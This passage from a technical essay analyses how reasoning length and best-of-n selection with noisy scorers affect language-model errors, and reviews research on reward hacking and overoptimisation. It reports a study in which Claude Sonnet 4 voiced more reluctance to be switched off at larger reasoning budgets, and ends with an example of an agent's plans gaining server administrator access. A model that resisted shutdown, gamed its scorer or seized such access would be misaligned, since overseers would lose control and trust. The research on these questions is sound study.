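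Suppose a question has two options and the model gives the right answer with probability p. If error is the squared distance between the answer and the truth, the average error is 2(1 − p), the squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and the variance is 2p(1 − p). The ratio of variance to average error is therefore p.

| Chance of the right answer | Error | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
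| 20% | 1.60 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.095 | 95% |

The share can therefore rise while behaviour becomes more reliable. When the chance of a right answer rises from 60% to 95%, two of the model's answers to the same question agree 90.5% of the time instead of 52%, but the model becomes more "incoherent" by this measure. Lowering the choice temperature raises the share on questions where the model favours the right answer and lowers it where the model favours a wrong one. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version of the measure based on KL divergence, but found similar trends with squared distances.

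The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For SWE-bench, each "answer" was the list of automated tests that the model's code passed. Other questions were about AI safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected.

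On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 responses came from ten prompts with different worked examples, with three responses to each prompt. The variance therefore includes changes in the model's answers between prompts as well as random sampling. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt could still look inconsistent, as with the pooled choice rates discussed earlier.

### Errors after naturally long reasoning

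Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of a model's error on questions it reasoned about for longer. This held for science questions, software tasks and safety questions. But the models also got more of the questions they reasoned about for longer wrong, so the difference might come from how hard those questions were.

To rule out that explanation, they split the responses to each question at the median reasoning length, or at the median number of actions for SWE-bench. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half, although average accuracy was similar in both halves.

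Accuracy barely differed, so this result can't be the harmless rise shown in the table. To illustrate what may be happening, suppose a model answers two questions with two options each. Its shorter responses are right 95% of the time on the first question and 5% on the second, while its longer responses are right 75% and 25% of the time. Both are right half the time overall, but variance makes up 9.5% of the error for the shorter responses and 37.5% for the longer ones. The longer responses follow the model's preferences less closely, whether those preferences are right or wrong, as they would at a higher choice temperature.

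Reasoning for longer may not have caused the inconsistency. A model may keep reasoning because its first attempt led to a contradiction, and then give a less certain answer. People's response times show a similar selection effect, since slow choices can be less accurate even when extra time would help.

Models tend to reason longer about problems that people find hard. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people short stories with a missing middle and asked which of two explanations fitted better. Across 160 stories, people's response times correlated with the number of tokens used by each of seven reasoning models, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.55 after adjusting for problem length. The study extends earlier work by de Varda and colleagues, which found the same kind of relationship on seven other reasoning tasks.

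People and models also made similar mistakes. People were correct 82.5% of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, got right, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. These results suggest that a long chain of thought is partly a sign of a hard problem. They are only weak evidence that people and models reason in the same way, because DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20, not significantly lower than R1's 0.33.

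The length of a single chain is also a noisy measure of effort. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation rose from 0.41 with one greedy response to 0.55 when Arthur averaged the lengths of 25 responses sampled at a temperature of 1. Arthur suggests that sampling lets the model explore more lines of reasoning, but averaging would probably have raised the correlation even without that exploration.

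### Larger reasoning budgets and averaged answers

Varying the reasoning budget is a better test of whether longer reasoning helps, because the experimenter then decides how much the model should think. Hägele and colleagues did this on GPQA using the providers' settings, which run from low to high for OpenAI's models and from 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Claude. Larger budgets improved performance and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced the share of error due to variance.

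If total error falls and variance makes up a smaller share of it, variance must have fallen too. So for every model except Sonnet 4, a larger budget seems to have made answers more consistent as well as more accurate. This doesn't follow for Sonnet 4, but its answers may also have become more consistent, because variance can fall even as it becomes a larger share of the total error.

The share differed much less between small and large budgets than between naturally short and long responses. We would expect this from the accumulation analogy, because a larger budget gives the model more chances to improve its answer on every question, while natural length also reflects how badly an attempt is going.

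Providers don't disclose how their budget settings work. Hägele and colleagues think that larger budgets help models notice and correct mistakes, but their evidence is weak. They counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, as a rough sign that it was reconsidering. On GPQA, how often it did so had no clear relationship with the share of error due to variance, and on MMLU, more frequent use was associated with a larger share of error due to variance. They also cite a study in which removing failed lines of reasoning improved accuracy, so models may not fully recover from a mistake even after they abandon the reasoning that contains it.

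Averaging separate answers has a more predictable effect. Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question. Each answer gave a probability for every option, and the researchers averaged these over groups of up to 32 answers. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and the bias stayed the same. The standard deviation therefore fell in proportion to 1/√E, which is why votes also follow a square-root law near a tie.

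Suppose a model chooses the right one of two options 40% of the time. The squared bias is 0.72 and the variance is 0.48. Averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.03, which reduces it from 40% of the error to 4%. But the average still favours the wrong option by 60% to 40%, so a system that acts on it will choose wrongly most of the time.

### Mistakes that accumulate over many steps

Averaging works because each answer starts afresh. In a single long attempt, each step starts from the result of the last one, so variance usually accumulates unless something corrects it. Hägele and colleagues studied this by training small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. In the test, the models took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, with each step starting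 from the result of the model's own previous step.

Variance made up a growing share of the error as the steps went on. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. These models always output their most probable token, so the variance comes from differences between starting points rather than random choices. The experiment shows how small errors can grow over a long series of steps, even at a sampling temperature of zero.

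As Qwen3 models grew larger, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy MMLU questions and a larger share on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was very noisy. The larger models were more accurate on both. Hägele and colleagues found that reasoning length predicted variance's share of the error better than model size did.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The share of a model's error that is random is only indirect evidence for this, since a model that makes one random error in a thousand choices scores close to 1, while a much less reliable model can score lower. The tasks also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers train a model on a badly specified objective, bias from that objective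 could become the main source of error as the model grows more capable.

### Tasks where more reasoning gives worse answers

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to rely on the wrong information. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find out when this happens. They tested nine reasoning models: three Claude models, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

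In one setup, the researchers set a reasoning budget in the prompt and told the model to use all of it. In the other, the model chose how long to reason, and they ranked five responses to each question by length. The first setup gives better evidence about the effect of longer reasoning, because the model doesn't decide how much to think.

The simplest task was to count objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant statistics or computer code, and the correct answer was always two. With irrelevant statistics, Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. With irrelevant code, it fell to about 80%. When the prompt set the reasoning budget, all three Claude models got worse with longer reasoning, while o3 stayed accurate with the statistics and improved with the code. When the prompt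 set no budget and contained five irrelevant statistics, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest.

In their reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distracting details. They also misapplied solutions they had learned. When a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, they tried to solve the puzzle instead. Adding distractions to such questions could help, because it made the puzzle harder to recognise.

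A second task shows more directly how reasoning can change which facts a model relies on. The models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. As the reasoning budget grew, Opus 4's predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got clearly worse, but Qwen3-32B improved. Showing the models 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades largely removed the problem.

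Opus 4 was giving weight to the wrong facts here, so a lower choice temperature wouldn't have helped. The examples helped because they gave it evidence about which facts mattered.

The third task used logic puzzles with many connected clues. When the models chose how long to reason, all nine were less accurate in their longer responses. When the prompt set the reasoning budget, the results were mixed and several models improved. A selection effect would produce this pattern if models reason longest when they are confused. In the longest responses, models often tested one hypothesis after another and doubted deductions they had already made.

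Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose weaknesses. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate with longer reasoning. Extra reasoning also did no harm on most of the tasks where larger models had earlier done worse than smaller ones, so the two kinds of failure probably have different causes.

### Statements about being switched off

Gema and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning changed how models answered 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about AI safety. One set contained 953 questions about self-preservation, such as whether the model is okay with being unplugged because its developers have built a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget increased, the share of its answers showing no wish to survive fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed around 71% to 72% for R1.

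Sonnet 4's overall rate of accepting being switched off crossed 50%, but a lower choice temperature could cause this even if reasoning didn't reverse its preference on any question. Suppose it accepted 95% of the time on 47% of the questions and 29% of the time on the rest, for an overall rate of 60%. If its choice temperature then fell to zero with no change in its preferences, it would always accept on the first group and never on the rest, so the overall rate would fall to 47%. Researchers would need the rate for each question at each reasoning budget to distinguish a change in preferences from a change in temperature.

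The reasoning suggests that new considerations played some part. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having feelings about its survival. With a small reasoning budget, it acknowledged some preference for continuing but discussed it in practical terms. With a large budget, it described reluctance and concern at greater length. It also often questioned whether these preferences were real or simulated.

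Noise matters too, at least on some questions. In a transcript that Hägele and colleagues chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in almost every sample when asked about being disconnected. If the model is this close to indifferent, small changes in the wording or the reasoning can greatly change its answer.

Gema and colleagues picked the self-preservation questions for discussion because they showed the clearest trends. Most results on the other sets, which included questions about seeking power and wealth, were flat or noisy. The self-preservation questions also measure a model's stated preferences, which may differ from what it does when an action would actually keep it running.

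### Matching pennies with and without reasoning

In most of these experiments, greater consistency is hard to separate from greater accuracy, because the right answer never changes. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) avoids this problem with tasks in which a player should sometimes choose at random. One is a version of matching pennies, where one player, Row, wants the two choices to match and the other, Column, wants them to differ.

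| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row gets k × u, Column gets u | Row gets u, Column gets 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | Row gets u, Column gets 2u | Row gets 2u, Column gets u |

Here u is a hypothetical prize of $10, $100 or $1,000, and k is 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, each player mixes their two actions so that the other player has no reason to prefer either of their own actions. Column's prizes don't change with k, so Row always plays Top half the time. Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

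Row may be tempted to play Top more often when k is large. If the opponent picks each side half the time, Top and Bottom are equally good when k = 2, but when k = 8, Top is worth 4.5u and Bottom only 1.5u. In Foster's experiment, six language models that reasoned before answering chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time at k = 8, about the same as the 96% of people who chose it in an earlier experiment.

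Foster compared play with and without reasoning for three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 4 (31B), Alibaba's Qwen3.8 (27B) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Each model answered 12 versions of the prompt 40 times each. The versions varied the letters for the two actions and their order. With a base prize of $100 and k = 8, Qwen3.8 chose Top 67% of the time when it answered immediately and almost always when it reasoned first.

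Reasoning let the prizes override Gemma 4's position bias. When it answered immediately at k = 4 and a prize of $100, it always chose whichever action came first in the prompt. Its overall rate for Top was 50%, but its answer to any given prompt never varied, so there was no noise for reasoning to reduce. With reasoning, it chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 prompts with k = 4 or k = 8, across the three prizes.

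When the prizes gave Row no reason to prefer either action, the models almost always chose the one listed first. With reasoning at k = 2, Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, Qwen3.8 in 1,432 and Nemotron in 1,438. These models behave like choosers with a very low temperature and a small position bias.

In Foster's other task, the model was instructed to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third, and the other letter the rest of the time. When the probabilities were unequal, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 with reasoning chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies. Nemotron chose the less likely letter 46 times with reasoning, compared with 1,450 times without. Reasoning roughly doubled Qwen3.8's average error in matching the stated probabilities, from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

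The models wrote out their reasoning at a sampling temperature of 1, so the text could vary between replies. This variation hardly affected the final choice, because different lines of reasoning led to the same answer. In the matching-pennies game, many replies contained the correct equilibrium probabilities, followed by an argument for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, but that it had to pick one action.

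Giving the models a random-number generator largely solved the problem when the prompt stated the probabilities. In the game, some models used the generator mainly when they had no strong reason to prefer an action. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions at k = 2 but in 7% at k = 4 and k = 8.

### Separating memory, sharpness and bias

Foster's results show that reasoning can make a model's choices more deterministic, but they don't show whether reasoning improves the model's judgement or makes the model follow its judgement more closely. Guiomar and colleagues tried to separate these effects in their experiment with four buttons, one of them biased, where the models also chose which buttons to sample. They compared eight reasoning models at low and high reasoning effort.

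They fitted memory and the sharpness of the final choice separately. The sharpness parameter is an inverse temperature, and each button's value is the log-probability that it is the biased one. If the model remembers all the evidence equally well and has no preference for particular buttons, a sharpness of 1 means it chooses each button as often as that button is likely to be the biased one. If two buttons remain, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, increasing the sharpness from 1 to 5 raises the chance of choosing the likelier one from 60% to 88%.

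Higher reasoning effort usually increased sharpness and also brought the models closer to weighting all the evidence equally. In one game, the evidence favoured one button until about the eleventh sample, then began to favour another. GPT-OSS-20B's fitted memory followed this change at high effort but kept favouring the first button at low effort. Longer reasoning can therefore sometimes help a model abandon an early conclusion as well as commit to a final one.

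Across the eight models, higher effort reduced the accuracy lost through poor final choices by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but it reduced the loss from poor decisions about which button to sample by only 3.0 points. The smaller improvement in sampling wasn't simply due to too little effort, since GPT-OSS-20B at high effort used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final choice.

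Some models also kept strong preferences for particular buttons regardless of the evidence. Like position bias, such a preference can determine the choice when the evidence is nearly balanced.

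## How decisive can selection become when the scorer is noisy?

With a perfect scorer, best-of-four selection picks the better of two actions 94% of the time, even if its true value is only 0.01 higher. Real scorers have noise, which is the random part of the difference between an action's score and its true value. If the noise is much larger than 0.01, which of the two actions scores higher is mostly luck.

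Whether more samples help depends on whether the scorer repeats its errors or makes new ones. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so if it underrates an action, it does so in every sample. A scorer that estimates a plan's value from a few random simulations makes a new error each time. A reward model's errors can also vary between samples, because it may score two wordings of the same action differently. Most scorers probably make both kinds of error.

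### Errors fixed for each action

Suppose each action's score is its true value plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation s, and the error never changes. The better action ranks first if its advantage Δ outweighs the difference between the two errors, which has standard deviation √2·s. This happens with probability

Φ(Δ/(√2·s)),

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. Once both actions are among the samples, drawing them again brings no new information about which is better.

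This probability rises with Δ at a rate of 1/(2√π·s) when Δ is zero. Matching that slope to a softmax's, as before, gives an effective β of about 1.13/s with many samples. When s = 0.1, β is about 11.3, and the system takes an action that is better by 0.01 only 52.8% of the time. For the system to take it 90% of the time, s would have to fall to about 0.0055.

These percentages are averages over many decisions. The scorer's errors are fixed within any one decision, so a system that draws many samples picks the same action each time that decision is repeated. An experimenter who repeated only one decision would find the system perfectly decisive, even though it picks the wrong action 47% of the time across decisions like it.

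Selection can even make a system less decisive in favour of better actions. If the base policy has inverse temperature β₀, then near a tie the best of n samples has

β ≈ β₀ × n/2ⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × 1.13/s.

The base policy's preference matters only when all the samples are the same action, which quickly becomes rare as n grows. For β₀ = 50, s = 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, the system picks the better action 62% of the time with one sample, 64% with two, 59% with four and 53% with sixteen. Accuracy falls at large n because the choice then depends almost entirely on the scorer, which distinguishes these two actions less reliably than the base policy does.

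### Errors drawn afresh for each sample

Suppose each sample's score has its own error, equal to s times a standard Gumbel variable. Best-of-n keeps the candidate with the highest noisy score, which by the Gumbel-max trick is exactly soft best-of-n with temperature s.

To see why, let wᵢ = exp(V(yᵢ)/s) for candidate yᵢ. A standard Gumbel variable falls below g with probability exp(−e^(−g)), so candidate i's noisy score, divided by s, falls below t with probability exp(−wᵢe^(−t)). Its density at t is the derivative, wᵢe^(−t) × exp(−wᵢe^(−t)). Multiplying this by the probability that every other candidate falls below t gives

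wᵢ × e^(−t) × exp(−e^(−t) × Σⱼwⱼ).

Only the first factor depends on i, so candidate i wins with probability wᵢ/Σⱼwⱼ. *ExpBoN* (2026) proves the result this way. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) presents it as a way to implement soft best-of-n by deliberately adding Gumbel noise to the scores.

As n grows, the system's choices approach the base policy tilted by exp(value/s). *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that soft best-of-n never moves further from the base policy, in KL divergence, than this limit. With two actions, the log-odds of the better one never exceed (β₀ + 1/s)Δ, so sampling adds at most 1/s to β. If s = 0.1, the base policy is indifferent and one action is better by 0.01, the system chooses that action about 52.5% of the time, whether it draws a hundred samples or a million.

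The same limit applies when there are many actions. Suppose their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and s is again 0.1. With a perfect scorer, the best of 100 samples would have an average value of 0.99, but with the noisy scorer the average can't exceed 0.90. A bound in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* implies that n samples fall short of that limit by at most a share of 9/(9 + n), so samples beyond the first hundred add little.

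Fixed and fresh errors give similar limits when the base policy is indifferent, but very different results when an action is rare. Suppose the base policy proposes an action once in a thousand samples, and that action is better than the alternative by 0.01. With fresh Gumbel errors of scale 0.1, drawn separately for each sample, the probability of choosing the rare action never rises above 0.11%, because the alternative has about a thousand times as many chances to get a large positive error. With fixed Gaussian errors of the same size, all samples of an action share one error, so extra samples of the alternative don't help it. A set of 3,000 samples almost always includes the rare action, and the system chooses it whenever the scorer rates it higher, which happens in about 50% of decisions. If the rare action were worse by 0.01, the system would still choose it in about 45%.

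### Why the tail of the noise matters

The limit of 1/s depends on the shape of the Gumbel distribution. To see what other noise does, suppose the winning score is t, measured from the value of the worse action. If the worse action produced it, the error was t, and if the better action produced it, the error was only t − Δ. The odds that the winner is the better action are therefore

(odds under the base policy) × f(t − Δ)/f(t),

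where f is the density of the errors. More samples help only by pushing t higher, so what matters is how quickly f falls in its upper tail.

The upper tail of a Gumbel distribution falls exponentially, so the ratio is about exp(Δ/s) however large t is. A Gaussian density falls faster the further out it goes, so the ratio keeps growing with t. Near a tie, fresh Gaussian errors add exactly m/s to β, where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables, roughly √(2 ln n) for large n. With a heavy-tailed density, which falls more slowly than any exponential, the ratio approaches 1 as t grows. An extreme score is then almost as likely to come from the worse action as from the better one, apart from the base policy's preference between them.

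The table shows how much n samples add to β near a tie, as a multiple of 1/s, where s is the scale of each error distribution. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom.

| Samples (n) | Gumbel errors | Gaussian errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.51 | 0.36 |
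| 1,000 | 1.00 | 3.24 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 4.86 | 0.004 |

Under Gaussian errors, β grows with the number of samples, but too slowly to be of much use. It takes about two million samples to double the β reached with 100. With s = 0.1, selecting from a million samples picks the better of two actions that differ by 0.01 only 62% of the time.

Best-of-n does so badly here because it uses only the highest score. If the system instead grouped the samples by action and compared the groups' average scores, n samples would give a β of about 0.8√n/s. For 100 samples that is 8/s, three times the β that best-of-n gives with the same scores.

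### When selection ends up choosing errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version of the heavy-tailed result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as true value plus an independent error and consider the average true value of options that score above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, this average falls back to the average across all options as the threshold rises, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. If the error's tail falls fast enough and the value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

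They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. The true values had a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1, so the score was usually mainly signal. With normal errors, the true value of the selected option kept rising as the number of samples grew. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose at first, but in five of six combinations it began to decline after about 100 to 1,000 samples. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has such a heavy tail that its mean is not finite, selection never improved the true value.

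The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seem to have light tails. The researchers used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from Meta's Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. A smaller reward model's scores for random strings of tokens also looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the scores and not the errors, and 16,000 samples are too few to show much about what a search over millions might find. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result also requires errors to be independent of true value, and they doubt that real errors are.

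Best-of-n avoids a failure that can occur in training with a KL penalty, where heavy-tailed errors can let a policy reach an enormous average score while staying almost identical to the base model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of ln n for a broad class of scores, including some with moderately heavy tails. This limits how far the score can rise, but the entire rise could still come from scoring error.

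### What repeated scoring removes

A developer can reduce fresh errors by scoring each action several times and averaging. Suppose a scorer has a fixed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each action, and a fresh error with a standard deviation of 0.1 each time it runs. With k scores per action, the limit on β is

1.13/√(0.05² + 0.1²/k).

This is about 10 for a single score, 16 for four scores and 22 for a hundred. Repeating the scoring can't raise it above 22.6, because repetition doesn't reduce the fixed error.

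Using several different scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work this out for questions with two possible answers. Each scorer's log-odds for the right answer vary between questions with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ, and any two scorers have a correlation of η. The best combination of m scorers is right with probability

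Φ(√(m/(σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))).

With σ = 2, one scorer is right 69% of the time. Ten scorers would be right 94% of the time if they were uncorrelated, but 81% of the time if their correlation were 0.25. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of scorers would be right only 84% of the time.

Judges built from language models share mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Compared with a single call to a randomly chosen judge, a majority vote over nine calls accepted slightly more right answers (95.5%, up from 93.1%) but also slightly more wrong ones (53.4%, up from 50.7%), and final accuracy hardly changed. On the science questions of GPQA, where the judges' errors were more independent, the nine-call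 majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, which raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

### Tests and judges that accept wrong answers

Many scorers for code and mathematics only accept or reject. If the system submits a random accepted answer, Iyengar's formula for its success on a task with n samples is

(τp/a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ).

Here p is the chance that a sample is right, τ is the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and a is the chance that it accepts a sample at all. More samples raise the second factor, the chance of having something to submit. They don't affect the first, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. In log-odds, that share is

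log-odds of a right answer under the base policy + ln(τ/φ),

where φ is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. The last term plays the same part as Δ/s under Gumbel noise, as the most that selection can add. If a model is right 20% of the time, and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the system's success rate can't exceed 69%. Ten samples already give 66%.

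*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of sampling on this scale, warned that unit tests for software sometimes pass faulty programs and fail correct ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes that perfect verifiers exist in only a few domains and that most available verifiers check a proxy for correctness.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how an imperfect verifier limits repeated sampling on two programming benchmarks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be faulty if they came from weaker models. Some of these models would not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

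Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each faulty program the system submitted. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if attempts cost nothing, and it was zero for weak models with a high penalty. This happens because easy tasks get an accepted program early, so later attempts mostly affect hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be faulty. If a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, submitting is worthwhile only when more than 80% of accepted programs are correct.

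Iyengar found that, among 17 models, the more capable ones had a larger share of their wrong programs pass the original tests, from 1.5% for the small Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, although it looks like the opposite pattern, because a strong model writes few wrong programs but those are more plausible. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

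A strict verifier can also lower accuracy when there are few samples to choose from. On SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt by a software agent solved 32.5% of the problems. When a language model checked each attempt and discarded those it rated less than 50% likely to be right, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the system had no other attempt to use after discarding a correct one. Iyengar's method therefore measures the verifier's errors on a small labelled sample before deciding how many answers to draw and how strictly to check them. Across several such problems, versions of the method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one problem.

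### When true quality rises and then falls

Ordinary noise makes selection less effective but not harmful. If the answers' true values and the scorer's errors are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations v and s, then on average a fixed share of the selected answer's lead in score, v²/(v² + s²), is real. With v = s, the top-scoring answer of 100 scores 3.5v above average but is really 1.8v better, while a perfect scorer would have found an answer 2.5v better. The selected answer's true value still rises, on average, with every extra sample.

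Quality can fall with more samples only if the highest scores are misleading in some more systematic way or the errors have heavy tails. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true value of an answer with score x is proportional to x¹²(1 − x). The true value rises until the score reaches about 0.92, then falls to zero at a score of 1. On a scale where the best answer is worth 1, the selected answer is worth 0.19 on average with one sample, 0.68 with 12 or 13, 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

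Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n increases, the average true value under best-of-n can change direction at most once. They call a rise followed by a fall "inference-time reward hacking". The theorem assumes that true value depends only on the score's rank, through a single relationship. On a benchmark that mixes several such relationships, the average could change direction more than once.

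To look for the pattern in trained reward models, the researchers used responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, stood in for true quality. They trained much smaller, 44-million-parameter reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 of AlpacaRM's comparisons, and in half the runs they reversed 25% of the labels at random. In some runs true quality rose and then fell as n grew, more markedly with reversed labels and less training data. In others it fell from the start, and in a few it fell or stayed flat before rising at large n.

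Gao and colleagues had already described this pattern in 2023 and called it overoptimisation, as Kwa and colleagues recount. Khalaf and colleagues borrowed Gao and colleagues' method of treating one reward model's scores as the true quality. The small proxy reward models in these experiments are far weaker than the reward models in use today, so the experiments are better evidence that quality can peak than of the n at which it would peak in a current system.

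### Softer selection and calibrated scorers

One remedy is to stop at the point where a little more selection would no longer raise the average true value. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds this point using a set of answers with both scores and true values. It adjusts n for best-of-n and β for soft best-of-n. The best β is the one at which score and true value are no longer correlated among the candidates, weighted by their chances of selection.

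They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, takes one more sample than that, and keeps the best. This lets a developer adjust the average number of samples smoothly. If scores are uniformly distributed, the result is almost the same as exponential tilting, since for the same average score its KL divergence from the base policy is at most 0.007 larger. But it relies on the scorer as much as tilting does, so it prevents reward hacking only if the developer chooses the right average number of samples.

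In a test with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, Khalaf and colleagues made the scorer misleading only for the top 5% of answers. From about 50 samples onwards, soft best-of-n with the best β gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In the experiments with trained reward models, soft best-of-n reached the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed nearly flat. When the scorer was misleading throughout, the best β was zero, which means ignoring the scorer.

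Wang and colleagues adjust the weight on the base policy as well as the weight on the scorer. Like Papagiannis and colleagues' decoding rule, theirs combines the power distribution with exponential tilting. It raises base probabilities to the power α and multiplies them by exp(β × score). They fit α and β on a few hundred questions with known answers. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, they paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was right 63.4% of the time, with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set. When the scorer was accurate, the fitted α was close to zero, so the choice depended mostly on the scores. When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, which is no better than guessing on these questions, the fitted β was negative, so a high score counted against an answer. The system was then more accurate than when it ignored the scorer.

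They extended the rule to a pool of four small language models on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. One model wrote the candidate answers, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. The table gives average accuracy with 20 to 200 candidates. The best-of-n column gives the accuracy of whichever uncalibrated score worked best.

| Model writing the answers | One sample | Best-of-n | Calibrated, softmax choice | Calibrated, highest score |
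|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from selection, and calibration adds at most about three points. For the two weakest writers, the fitted rule relied mainly on the scores from Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four. In every row, taking the highest calibrated score did slightly better than choosing by softmax. Choosing more randomly protects a system when the scorer's highest scores are misleading, but once the scores are weighted correctly, the remaining randomness only adds mistakes.

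## Does selection amplify instrumental advantages that the evaluator does not measure?

A scorer usually measures only some of a plan's effects. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to fix a program, and 5% of the plans it proposes also include getting administrator access to the company's servers. That access could help with many later tasks, but the scorer may only check how well the program works. Whether selection makes such plans more common depends on how access and score are related across candidates.

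### The covariance rule

For each plan y, let the selection weight w(y) be its probability after selection divided by its probability under the base policy. The average weight under the base policy is 1, because the probabilities after selection sum to one. Let g(y) be 1 if the plan has some trait, such as obtaining access, and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's share of plans is E[g] before selection and E[wg] afterwards, where both averages are over the base policy. Therefore

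change in the trait's share = E[wg] − E[w]E[g] = Cov(w, g).

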